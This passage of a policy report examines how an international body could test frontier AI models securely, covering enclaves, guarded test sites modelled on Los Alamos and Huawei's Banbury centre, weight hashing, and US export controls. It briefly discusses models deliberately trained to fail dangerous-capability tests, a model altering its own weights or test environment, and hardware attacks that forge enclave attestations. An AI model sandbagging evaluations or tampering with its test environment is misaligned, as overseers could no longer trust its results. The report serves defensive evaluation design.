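| The model's answers | Hidden unless both agree otherwise | Sees them if the program releases them |
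| Score | As agreed | As agreed |

A test inside an enclave can give the tester the model's answers, not just a single score. In the 2026 trial, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff marked them, while Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

Some information can leak even if the enclave works perfectly. Tinfoil (2026), a company that promotes enclaves for this purpose, notes that developers may regard even the size of the weights as sensitive. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its length, so anyone watching the connection could estimate the model's size. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester may also be able to work out parts of the model's architecture if the program releases token probabilities in its results. Both sides therefore have to consider what someone could infer from the results as well as their explicit content.

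### Why the questions need protection

Most arguments about access concern the developer's secrets, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that existing methods do too little to protect the evaluator's. A developer that promises not to log questions sent through its API could still include them in its training data by accident.

Such accidents seem to be common with published benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 study in which leaked questions raised scores, especially those of larger models. On a dangerous-capability test, an inflated score would cause a false alarm. A facility should worry more about a score that is too low because a developer that knew the questions trained the model to fail or refuse those questions and left the rest of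 its dangerous knowledge intact.

Test questions about weapons can also be dangerous themselves. A good bioweapons test shows where an amateur would get stuck, and the American government has classified its tests of advanced hacking ability. Member states might be unwilling to show such questions to one another, let alone to a company. An enclave could in principle accept an encrypted set of questions from each state and return the results only to that state.

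*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that contracts and rules against logging "have long kept external test prompts confidential". If this is right, enclaves fix a problem that has rarely occurred. But Isaac, Messing and Lum all work for Google, and an outside tester cannot easily check what a developer's computers have stored. A government with classified questions would probably want stronger assurance than a history without leaks.

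Hiding the questions from the developer also prevents it from noticing a tester who uses an unmitigated model to plan a real attack. The developer can't point out that a question was badly worded or that the test used the model incorrectly, which matters more if the result could delay a release. Attestation would at least let the developer confirm that the approved program had produced the result.

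### Code that one side won't show

The procedure is simplest when both sides can read the whole program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the balances, announces who has more and deletes everything.

The code that runs a model also contains developer secrets. In the 2024 trial, the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with an unreleased Claude model. If the developer hides the code, the facility can't tell whether the code copies the test questions and sends them out of the enclave.

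Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would contain basic operations from open-source libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. A program confirms that the hidden code follows this rule. The facility then knows that the code can't leak the test questions, even though it doesn't know what the code does.

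In Google's own trial, AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

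Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud, some unseen code and the service that verified the machine. This setup protected AVERI better than an ordinary API would have, but AVERI still relied heavily on Google's honesty. The report acknowledges each of these weaknesses, so its phrase "cryptographic guarantees" seems too strong. The weaknesses are probably fixable, and the plan is to return to them in later work. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

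Even with perfect software, users would still need some trust in the chipmakers. Nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild the lowest layers of code on their processors, and these companies also certify the chips' signing keys. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are identical for every customer, so the operator of a machine can't use them against a particular target. But AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, and a member state that wanted to hide questions from the US government might wonder whether that government could force a manufacturer to certify a false key.

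### Speed and size

Both trial reports give the loss of speed as less than 5 per cent, but neither group measured it. The 2026 report takes the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the processors. If the figure is right, a test that ran the machine continuously for 28 days would take only about 1.4 days longer. Even a slowdown of 20 per cent would add less than six days.

The actual slowdown will depend on the test. Much of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI processor. A model that writes long answers spends most of its time computing inside the AI processor, so it should lose little speed. Tests that constantly move data between the two, such as those that export activations, could slow down more.

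Model size is a more serious problem. The number of processors needed just to hold the weights is at least

parameters × bytes per parameter / memory per processor

The H100 in the 2026 trial had 80 gigabytes of memory. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. It would need at least 25 H100s, not counting the memory it uses while running. With eight H100s per server, that requires at least four servers.

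Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of this kind and describe confidential clusters as their next milestone. Each server would have to prove what it was running and encrypt its traffic with the others. The 2024 report warns that even with encryption, the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary details of the model, and that researchers have yet to address this. None of this looks impossible, but neither group tried a model spread over several machines. The trials so far have covered only small models, which developers have the least reason to protect.

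Loading a large model shouldn't take long, since 2 terabytes would arrive in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Human work took up most of the time in the 2024 trial, and the participants in 2026 also thought that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing speed. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time, which would be inconvenient for a facility with staff in Europe working with a developer in California.

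### Who should house the machine

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to keep out attackers who work through software, including a cloud company's own administrators. In 2025 several groups of academic researchers showed that an attacker who can open the machine can do much more. They connected small, inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory, then recorded or redirected the encrypted traffic. On many server processors, the same data written to the same address always look the same after encryption. An attacker who watches long enough can recognise repeated values and work out secrets without breaking the encryption.

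Some of these attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running in an enclave. The other side checks the signature, finds it genuine, and sends its secrets to an ordinary computer.

This undermines a claim in *Double Blind Evals* that a cloud provider could not read the data even by physically inspecting the memory. *Double Blind Evals* concedes that the enclave can no longer be trusted if a chip's secrets leak, but says the provider would probably need the manufacturer's help to betray a customer. An owner with the right equipment may not need that help. Chip makers generally reply that enclaves are not meant to prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but less reassuring when the machine's owner has a strong interest in its contents.

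Users of an enclave can refuse attestations from hardware or software with a known flaw. *Attestable Audits* describes this kind of revocation as the response to newly discovered attacks. But revocation only prevents later losses, and some hardware flaws will last until someone replaces the chips.

If the facility housed the machine, the developer would have to treat the encrypted weights almost like an ordinary copy. It could reasonably insist on the same RAND security level for the building, and American law might count even the encrypted file as an export. If the developer housed the machine, the weights would be no more exposed than before, but the developer could try to extract the questions. The developer should probably house the machine, because the facility can replace leaked questions, at some cost, but nobody can recall leaked weights.

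The largest commercial cloud companies may not be a neutral choice because they have their own interests in frontier AI. Google develops frontier models, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. A smaller provider might be more neutral but have weaker security.

The facility's best option is probably a locked room at the developer's data centre, with cameras and seals that its own staff monitor. The 2025 attacks required physical access to the hardware, which guards are good at preventing. The facility would still want to inspect the machine before sealing it, in case someone had already tampered with it. Needing people on site removes part of the appeal of enclaves, but those staff would only have to watch the machine, and testers could run the test from anywhere.

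### The version supplied and open-ended tests

An enclave can show that a test ran on a particular file, because the approved program can hash the weights and include the hash in the signed result. The hash doesn't show whether the file was the strongest version of the model, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, or whether customers later got the same model. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change a good deal during a pre-release test lasting 20 working days. Matching the tested model to the released one requires evidence from the developer's production systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that audits able to rule out serious deception by a developer were not yet feasible.

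Open-ended testing is difficult for a different reason. Experts looking for dangerous abilities read an answer, change their approach and try again, rather than working through a fixed list. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on a five-question test took almost 27 minutes of human time. At that rate, a team that changed its program 20 times a day would spend about nine hours on approvals.

The two sides could avoid most of this by approving a more general program once. It might give the testers a chat window and send the model's answers only to them. They could then ask anything they liked, though the developer would have to accept not seeing what they did. This seems workable for ordinary questions and answers, and AVERI already received full answers in the 2026 trial.

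Deeper tests are harder to arrange because they use activations and gradients, which can reveal much more about the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give testers useful signals from inside the model without showing them the weights, and a controlled exit that would limit how much anyone could extract. One simple control is to cap the total data leaving the enclave. With a 1-gigabyte cap, a tester could take out far less than 1 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. But neither a cap nor a limit on network traffic would do much to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

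Tests of AI agents are the least suited to enclaves. An enclave keeps secrets partly by preventing its software from sending messages freely to the outside, but an agent in a hacking test needs other computers to attack. The facility could put a simulated network inside the enclave, but that would make the approved program much larger and harder to inspect. A test that needs the open internet, as some of AISI's do, would weaken the isolation that the enclave is meant to provide.

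Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could eventually make hacking tests safer, because the machine would stop if a model altered its own weights or test environment. That would require the machine to keep measuring itself during the test. If it took hashes only at the start, they would not change when a model later altered the code in memory.

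## Testing on a guarded site

Since enclaves need guards anyway, a facility could rely mainly on the guards and let vetted staff work with an ordinary copy of the model. Two precedents come close to this. In 2025, OpenAI put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. From 2010, a centre in the English town of Banbury inspected source code from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

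### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. OpenAI and Microsoft would put o1 or another OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3 by 28 August. The laboratory had moved the machine to a classified network earlier that year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, also announced that OpenAI's models were running on the classified machine.

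Los Alamos National Laboratory almost certainly has a copy of o3's weights, although none of these announcements uses the word "weights". A computer can't run a model without them, and a classified network would normally have no connection to OpenAI's servers. In January, the laboratory also described a plan to "install" the models on Venado. OpenAI and the laboratory don't explain in these announcements how the weights got there, whether they are encrypted, who holds any keys, or whether the model still has its refusal training.

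The US government controls the site. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the NNSA. OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use the model through a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. It isn't clear whether OpenAI can veto a use. It probably can't switch the model off the way it could for an ordinary customer.

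The Los Alamos case shows that a developer will let weights leave its premises if the recipient is a cleared laboratory of its own state. It is weaker evidence about an international facility. The laboratories are using the model for research, such as studying how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, rather than testing it for other governments. Customers had been able to use o3 since April, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the August announcement, so the model was neither secret nor OpenAI's best. Los Alamos also had decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets.

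OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that the company presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration. An international testing facility would have less to offer in return.

### Who ran the Huawei centre

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's telephone network. The government worried about relying on a Chinese company for critical infrastructure, and in 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on safeguards. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury that November. Its staff looked for weaknesses in equipment that British networks used or planned to use.

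Huawei owned the centre, paid for all of it and employed its staff. But the staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the clearances and could therefore block an appointment. The first director mentioned in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015) had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Huawei drafted the job description for his replacement, and GCHQ approved it. The two then agreed on a shortlist, a GCHQ official chaired the interviews, and Huawei ratified the choice.

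Members of Parliament found it odd that Huawei employed its own inspectors. In June 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee recommended that GCHQ employ them instead, or that the government at least strengthen its oversight. The committee also asked why the centre was only then approaching full strength. The UK Government (2013) replied that the centre had only existed since 2010.

The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the arrangement and decided that the staff should remain Huawei employees. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) gives his reasons. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for non-employees. The government might also have become liable for losses if GCHQ had placed itself between Huawei and its customers. An AI developer could similarly object that confidentiality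 agreements cover software or data it licenses from others, so a facility should ask about such agreements well before a test.

Darroch also recommended an oversight board, which began work in early 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. The board aimed for consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. Each year GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the centre's technical competence. The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

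The auditors repeatedly found no major concerns, but some of their minor findings show how a company could influence its inspectors. The first audit found that Huawei's British management had set bonuses for the centre's staff without asking the centre's managers. In 2020, Huawei was late in fulfilling six of nine hardware requests. The board said that this hadn't affected the centre's work. However, a similar delay could use up much of a 28-day testing window.

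Hiring was slow as well. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers, and only eight people took up the jobs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2016 report. Vetting typically took another six months, during which colleagues had to escort the new recruits. An international facility would need vetting that several governments and developers all accepted, which would probably take longer.

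In 2014 the centre also had two arrangements to do work for the benefit of foreign governments, with the approval of both Huawei and the British government. A similar arrangement might suit AI testing, since developers would have to trust only one country's staff, but the other governments would have to rely on that country's work.

### What the board found each year

The board published seven annual reports between 2015 and 2021, each mainly about the year before.

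| Year of work | Product evaluations | Matching the inspected code to the code in use | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | The centre was building tools for comparison | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 10 | Early work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | – | Huawei had sent only part of its code and could not rebuild a product consistently | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
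| 2017 | 27 | One of four trial products could be rebuilt | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No operator could use that product, and work on the others was unfinished | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | The centre matched eight product builds | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | Huawei supplied eight builds that met the requirement | No overall improvement in software quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2017 report concluded that the risks were under control, although the centre had spent years inspecting incomplete code. When Huawei delivered the code again during 2017, every package contained more code than its earlier version. The difference may have been an innocent result of how Huawei prepared the files.

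The HCSEC Oversight Board became much more critical after that. In its 2019 report, the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and said that the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not Chinese state interference.

Huawei executives sat on the board that unanimously agreed to this report. Inspectors on the company's payroll could therefore still produce damaging findings, at least when a government agency led the board. Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A developer that didn't need a facility's member states as customers might be less willing to cooperate.

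The centre usually sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national importance, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while British operators protected their networks. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report. A facility might want a similar right to warn its member governments about a model's dangerous ability before discussing the details with the developer.

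### Why matching the code was so hard

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors in Banbury read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. In theory, a binary could contain a backdoor that was not in the source code the inspectors read.

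Inspectors can rule this out by compiling the inspected code again and comparing the result with the binary in use. This works if the same code always produces an equivalent binary, but Huawei's usually didn't. Its build computers still contained files from earlier builds. Some of its compilers were out of date and gave different results from one run to the next. Components with identical version numbers sometimes differed significantly. So when two binaries differed, the centre couldn't easily tell a hidden change from an accidental one.

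The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report described one success, a broadband product that Huawei could now rebuild consistently. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software their networks didn't have. By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC still doubted that the results would last, because Huawei was producing them through a special project rather than its normal process. The Strategist's *Huawei*, a commentary on the first four reports, concluded that it is very difficult to assess products well enough to be sure nobody can use them to spy.

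In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this and so couldn't rely on tests done in other countries.

US export law also hampered the testing centre in Britain, even though the British government and Huawei both wanted it to continue. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, and it later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which owned the centre. The centre had difficulty getting some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that wasn't on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board said in its 2021 report that this was the only way to keep the centre running.

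### Matching the tested weights to the released weights

A facility would have a similar problem, because testing a model is of little use if the developer then releases a different one. The problem is easier for AI in one respect, because the weights that testers run can be the same file the developer later uses to serve customers, with no compiler in between. A cryptographic hash can then show whether the two files are identical.

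A common type of hash turns a file of any size into a number of 256 bits. Two different files would have the same hash by chance about once in 2^256 tries, or roughly 1 in 10^77, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a matching file on purpose. A frontier model is usually spread over many processors, so it is convenient to hash each piece of the weights and then hash the list:

h = H(H(W_1) ‖ H(W_2) ‖ … ‖ H(W_n))

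Here W_1 to W_n are the pieces, H is the hash function and ‖ joins its inputs. The check would go like this:

1. The facility's staff compute the hash themselves on the machine that runs the test, and they record it with the results.
2. At release, the developer's computers compute the hash of the weights they load to serve customers.
3. The facility compares the two values and repeats the check later without warning.

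Hashing a 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second would take about 17 minutes. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the facility could keep it after the developer had taken the model away.

Step 2 is the difficult one, since a dishonest developer could send the old hash while serving a new model. Attestation from the developer's own servers would help. Alternatively, inspectors could visit a data centre and check a random selection of machines. If a tenth of the servers were running different weights, a check of 30 would find at least one such server about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The check would be much less likely to catch a developer that used different weights on only a few servers.

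The facility could also query the released model through the public API and compare its behaviour with the tested model's. If the tested model chose a particular answer 30 per cent of the time and the released one 20 per cent, with 300 samples from each, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. But the cause might be a new instruction rather than new weights.

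Even an honest developer may have good reasons to release a different file. It might quantise the weights, which changes the hash completely but often changes behaviour only slightly. The facility could test the quantised version, or repeat the conversion and check that it gets the same file. Repeating the conversion only works if the developer's software gives the same result every time, which is the problem Huawei had.

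An unmitigated model, meaning one without refusal training, has different weights from the version that customers get, so their hashes can never match. The facility should record a hash for each and ask for the training records that connect them. It could also fine-tune the release version until it stops refusing, then repeat the ability tests. If the scores are close to those of the unmitigated version, the two probably have similar abilities.

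### When the same weights behave differently

A model can behave differently even when the hashes match, because a developer can change its standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the filters, or tools such as a web browser without changing the weights. In the international network's 2024 pilot, prompting alone moved one model's reading score by more than nine points.

The facility could hash these parts too and combine the results:

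h_system = H(h_weights ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_filters ‖ h_tools ‖ h_settings)

A combined hash would reveal that something had changed but not whether the change mattered. Correcting a comma in the system prompt would alter it just as much as switching off the bioweapons filter. The facility would have to keep the separate hash of each component and agree with the developer on which changes require a new test. New weights, a weaker filter or a powerful new tool probably should, while a small change of wording might need only a few spot checks.

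Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically once those no longer hold. They also recommend new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour.

Some findings should last longer than others. If the facility tests an unmitigated model with the best prompts and tools it can find, it gets an estimate of the most the model can do. A new system prompt is unlikely to change that estimate much, though a better tool might. A test of safeguards can go out of date as soon as the developer adjusts a filter. No hash can cover the instructions and tools that customers add themselves, so the facility would need to test a range of them.

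### Two ways to arrange a guarded site

The testers could visit the developer, or the developer could place its own sealed machines in the facility's building. Both could work with existing technology if the two sides settle the following points in a contract before the test.

| | Testers visit the developer | The developer's machines stand at the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | The developer guards the building, and the facility holds the key to its own workroom | The facility guards the building, and both sides must be present to open a machine |
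| Logs | The developer records entry and outgoing traffic, and the facility keeps the questions and answers | The facility keeps the questions and answers, and the developer receives tamper alarms and a record of how much data left |
| Computing power | The developer supplies an agreed amount and can add more | The number of machines delivered sets the limit |
| Right to publish | The facility decides, after the developer has had a fixed time to point out errors and secrets | The same |

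Visits are easier to set up because the developer already has the hardware, its engineers are nearby when something breaks, and the weights stay where they are. If a test needs twice as many processors as planned, the developer can provide them the same day, but it may not want to take them from its own research. The contract should therefore guarantee a minimum amount of computing power for the whole testing period.

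The main weakness of visits, as with an API, is that the facility's questions pass through the developer's computers in readable form. The developer can also end the visit by cancelling the testers' badges, and foreign testers may need a US licence even if they never take anything home.

Sealed machines would give the facility more independence. The developer would deliver servers with the weights encrypted on their disks, and engineers from both sides would install them in a locked room. A representative of the developer would enter the decryption key, and the machines would erase the key if anyone opened the case. A single cable with a data limit would connect the machines to the facility's terminals. The developer would have no remote connection, so it couldn't read the questions or shut down a test from outside.

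Repairs would be awkward because a broken disk might hold both the developer's weights and the facility's questions. Neither side could take the disk away, so they would have to destroy it together. The seals would also have to withstand tampering by the building's owner, who could work on the machines undisturbed for weeks, so the developer would probably want its own guard or camera in the room.

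The Huawei centre is some evidence that two sides with little trust in each other can agree on a building. In 2018 it moved to new premises that British security officials judged secure enough and that Huawei's headquarters accredited to hold all of the company's source code. Venado is a partial precedent for running a model out of its developer's reach, although there the government controlled both the computer and the building.

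Computing power could limit how quickly the facility tests models. If the servers for one model processed 2,000 tokens per second, a series of hacking tests that used a billion tokens would take almost six days. The facility might want to repeat that series with different settings while other teams tested for bioweapons risks, so it would need several sets of machines from each developer. Someone would have to pay for these machines, and they would soon be out of date.

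The right to publish needs careful drafting in either layout. In Banbury, members of the oversight board needed the owner's written consent to disclose confidential information, and the National Security Adviser decided who received the annual reports. The system worked because the government wanted to publish. An AI developer facing a bad result could delay its consent until after it had released the model. A better rule would give the developer perhaps five working days to object to specific passages, after which the facility could publish the rest. The developer would have no say over the conclusions. The facility would also need the right to send its full findings to member governments immediately.

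The facility should also be free to choose what it tests. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of which Huawei products the centre examined, and the oversight board objected that no contract should do this.

A facility would probably do best to start with visits, because they require less from developers and no new machines. Sealed machines would be worth the expense for classified questions that member states refuse to bring to a company's premises, or if developers keep cutting visits short. If the facility were outside the United States, an American developer would also have to satisfy US export controls before shipping the machines and the weights on them.

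## The US control on exporting model weights, 2025 to 2026

From January 2025 to November 2026, American regulations required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The government never enforced this requirement and has repealed it. An American developer could probably send its weights to a facility in Europe today without a licence, unless the Commerce Department demanded one from that particular company, as it did from Anthropic in June 2026.

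The control came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that regulates exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. A week before President Biden left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created an export control category for model weights, 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that model weights had never faced export restrictions before.

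### What 4E091 covered

The category covered closed models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and be just over the limit. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.)

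Open-weight models were exempt because US export regulations don't apply to technology that its owner has published. Models built on top of an open one were usually exempt too. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control applied to them only if the developer had added a large amount of further training:

extra operations > the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model

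The threshold for closed models could also rise. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces most of the rule's text, includes a note exempting any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. Presumably there was little point in controlling a model that foreigners could match with a free download. Because the note compared computing power rather than ability, a closed model could have remained subject to export control even if an open model had caught up with it using much less computing power.

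The rule also applied to weights made abroad. A company that used controlled American chips to train a model above the threshold in a foreign data centre needed an American licence to send the weights anywhere. The rule covered fine-tuned and quantised versions too, so a facility that fine-tuned a model to test it would have created another controlled file.

### Who could receive weights without a licence

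The licence requirement applied even to exports to Britain. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed allies. The allies were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the EU. Switzerland, India, Singapore and China were not on the list.

An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let organisations headquartered in the listed countries receive weights without a licence. They could keep the weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The site had to meet strict security standards, including an annual outside audit and storage devices that no other organisation used. It also had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence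 services.

One of these standards would have made white-box testing difficult. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the site could offer only a narrow interface, such as one for queries or fine-tuning. For a 2-terabyte model, the cut-off would be

8 × 2 × 10^12 bits / 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1 megabit per second

At that speed, exporting the activations for a 1,000-token answer, at 2 megabytes per token, would take almost four and a half hours, so testers would have had to run their probes next to the model.

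BIS set similar storage rules for validated end users, the data-centre companies it had approved in advance to receive AI chips. These companies could store controlled weights only in a listed country or at a secure site elsewhere that a company from a listed country owned or ran.

Britain's AISI could probably have used the exception to receive weights in London if its computers met the security standards. Singapore's institute, which led much of the international network's joint testing, could not have used it.

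### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the security standards. Two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

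A US agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, and BIS took another 18 months to do so. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the Commerce Department's announcement was itself a rule. Agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can vote to reject them. The department argued that it had only taken a first step towards repeal and explained how it would use its enforcement staff.

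In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, because the department had applied that decision to every exporter and had in practice removed their obligations. GAO also took the department's prediction of a "significant positive impact" on the market as evidence that the decision was more than an internal matter. It concluded that the department should have sent the announcement to Congress. The rule remained legally in effect.

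The licence requirement was still law, but the government had promised developers not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the limitation period for violations is five years. A company that sent controlled weights abroad in October 2026 could, in theory, face a penalty until October 2031. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for relying on the government's own announcement, but a cautious legal department might still have refused to let its company send weights to a foreign testing body during this period.

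BIS never enforced the control, so nobody knows how officials would have handled an application from an international testing facility. A presumption of denial can be close to a ban or can allow approval for an applicant with a good case.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 is among the parts removed. The firm's list of what BIS kept includes an exception for chip manufacturing but nothing on model weights.

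BIS doesn't seem to have replaced the control. The new restrictions it announced cover advanced chips, chip manufacturing and data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Weights for a general-purpose model probably now fall under EAR99, the category that normally covers technology not on the control list, though a model built for weapons design might fall under another entry. Companies can send EAR99 technology to most countries without a licence, but they still need permission for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

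The November rule has more effect on the sealed machines that a developer might place in a facility's building. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, but not to Switzerland. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them, so a developer that kept ownership of its machines in Singapore might not need a licence.

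Another new restriction applies to chips for data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 NVIDIA H100 processors. That is roughly 30 times the minimum needed to run a trillion-parameter model, so a facility could probably let Chinese developers run a few models on its machines without reaching the limit.

### Following the weights to Geneva

Suppose an American developer sends the weights of a closed model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, to a facility in Geneva. British, Indian and Chinese testers work there. US law could require permission at several points:

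- The developer makes an export when it sends the file out of the United States, whether on a disk or over a network.
- The facility makes a reexport if it sends a copy from Switzerland to another foreign country. American law still applies because the weights came from the United States.
- The facility makes a deemed reexport when it lets a British, Indian or Chinese tester read the weights in Geneva. The law treats this as sending them to the tester's own country. There is no deemed reexport to a Swiss tester in Switzerland.
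- If the same testers read the weights in California instead, the developer makes a deemed export.

The 2025 rule's exception for allies depended on where an organisation had its headquarters, not on where the weights were held, so a facility headquartered in London could have used it for a laboratory in Geneva. The rule also waived deemed-export licences for permanent employees of organisations based in listed countries, whatever the employees' nationality.

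A facility headquartered in Geneva would have had neither advantage. If it had still obtained a licence, an older part of the regulations could generally have let it share the technology with permanent employees from a group of partner countries that includes Britain and India. For employees of other nationalities, including Chinese, that part requires further safeguards, such as a security clearance from the host government or screening for close ties to embargoed countries. BIS can also attach stricter conditions to a licence.

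| Event | 2025 rule, headquarters in Geneva | 2025 rule, headquarters in London | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights travel to Geneva | Licence, normally refused | No licence if the site was secure enough | Probably no licence |
| A British or Indian employee reads them | Allowed if the facility had a licence without stricter conditions | No separate licence | Probably no licence |
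| A Chinese employee reads them | Further safeguards, and BIS could forbid it | No separate licence, but no unescorted access for former Chinese officials | Probably no licence, unless the employee works for a barred body |
| The facility sends a copy to an institute in India | New licence, normally refused | New licence, normally refused | Probably no licence |

The London version would have helped less than its surprisingly generous treatment of Chinese employees suggests. A tester on loan from a Chinese government institute might not have counted as a permanent employee of the facility and, as a current or former Chinese official, could not have entered the data centre without an escort.

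It is also unclear how BIS would have treated a facility owned by a dozen states. The 2025 rule referred to the headquarters of a recipient's "ultimate parent company", but an international organisation has no parent company. BIS might have considered only the location of the facility's headquarters, or objected to member states that were not on the list.

All of this assumes that testers can read or copy the weights. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export if the user can't download it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic called that view into question.

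### Encrypted weights in an enclave

If the United States restricted weights again, a developer might try to avoid the licence requirement by sending them encrypted. Section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations provides that sending or storing encrypted technology is not an export under four conditions:

1. The technology is unclassified.
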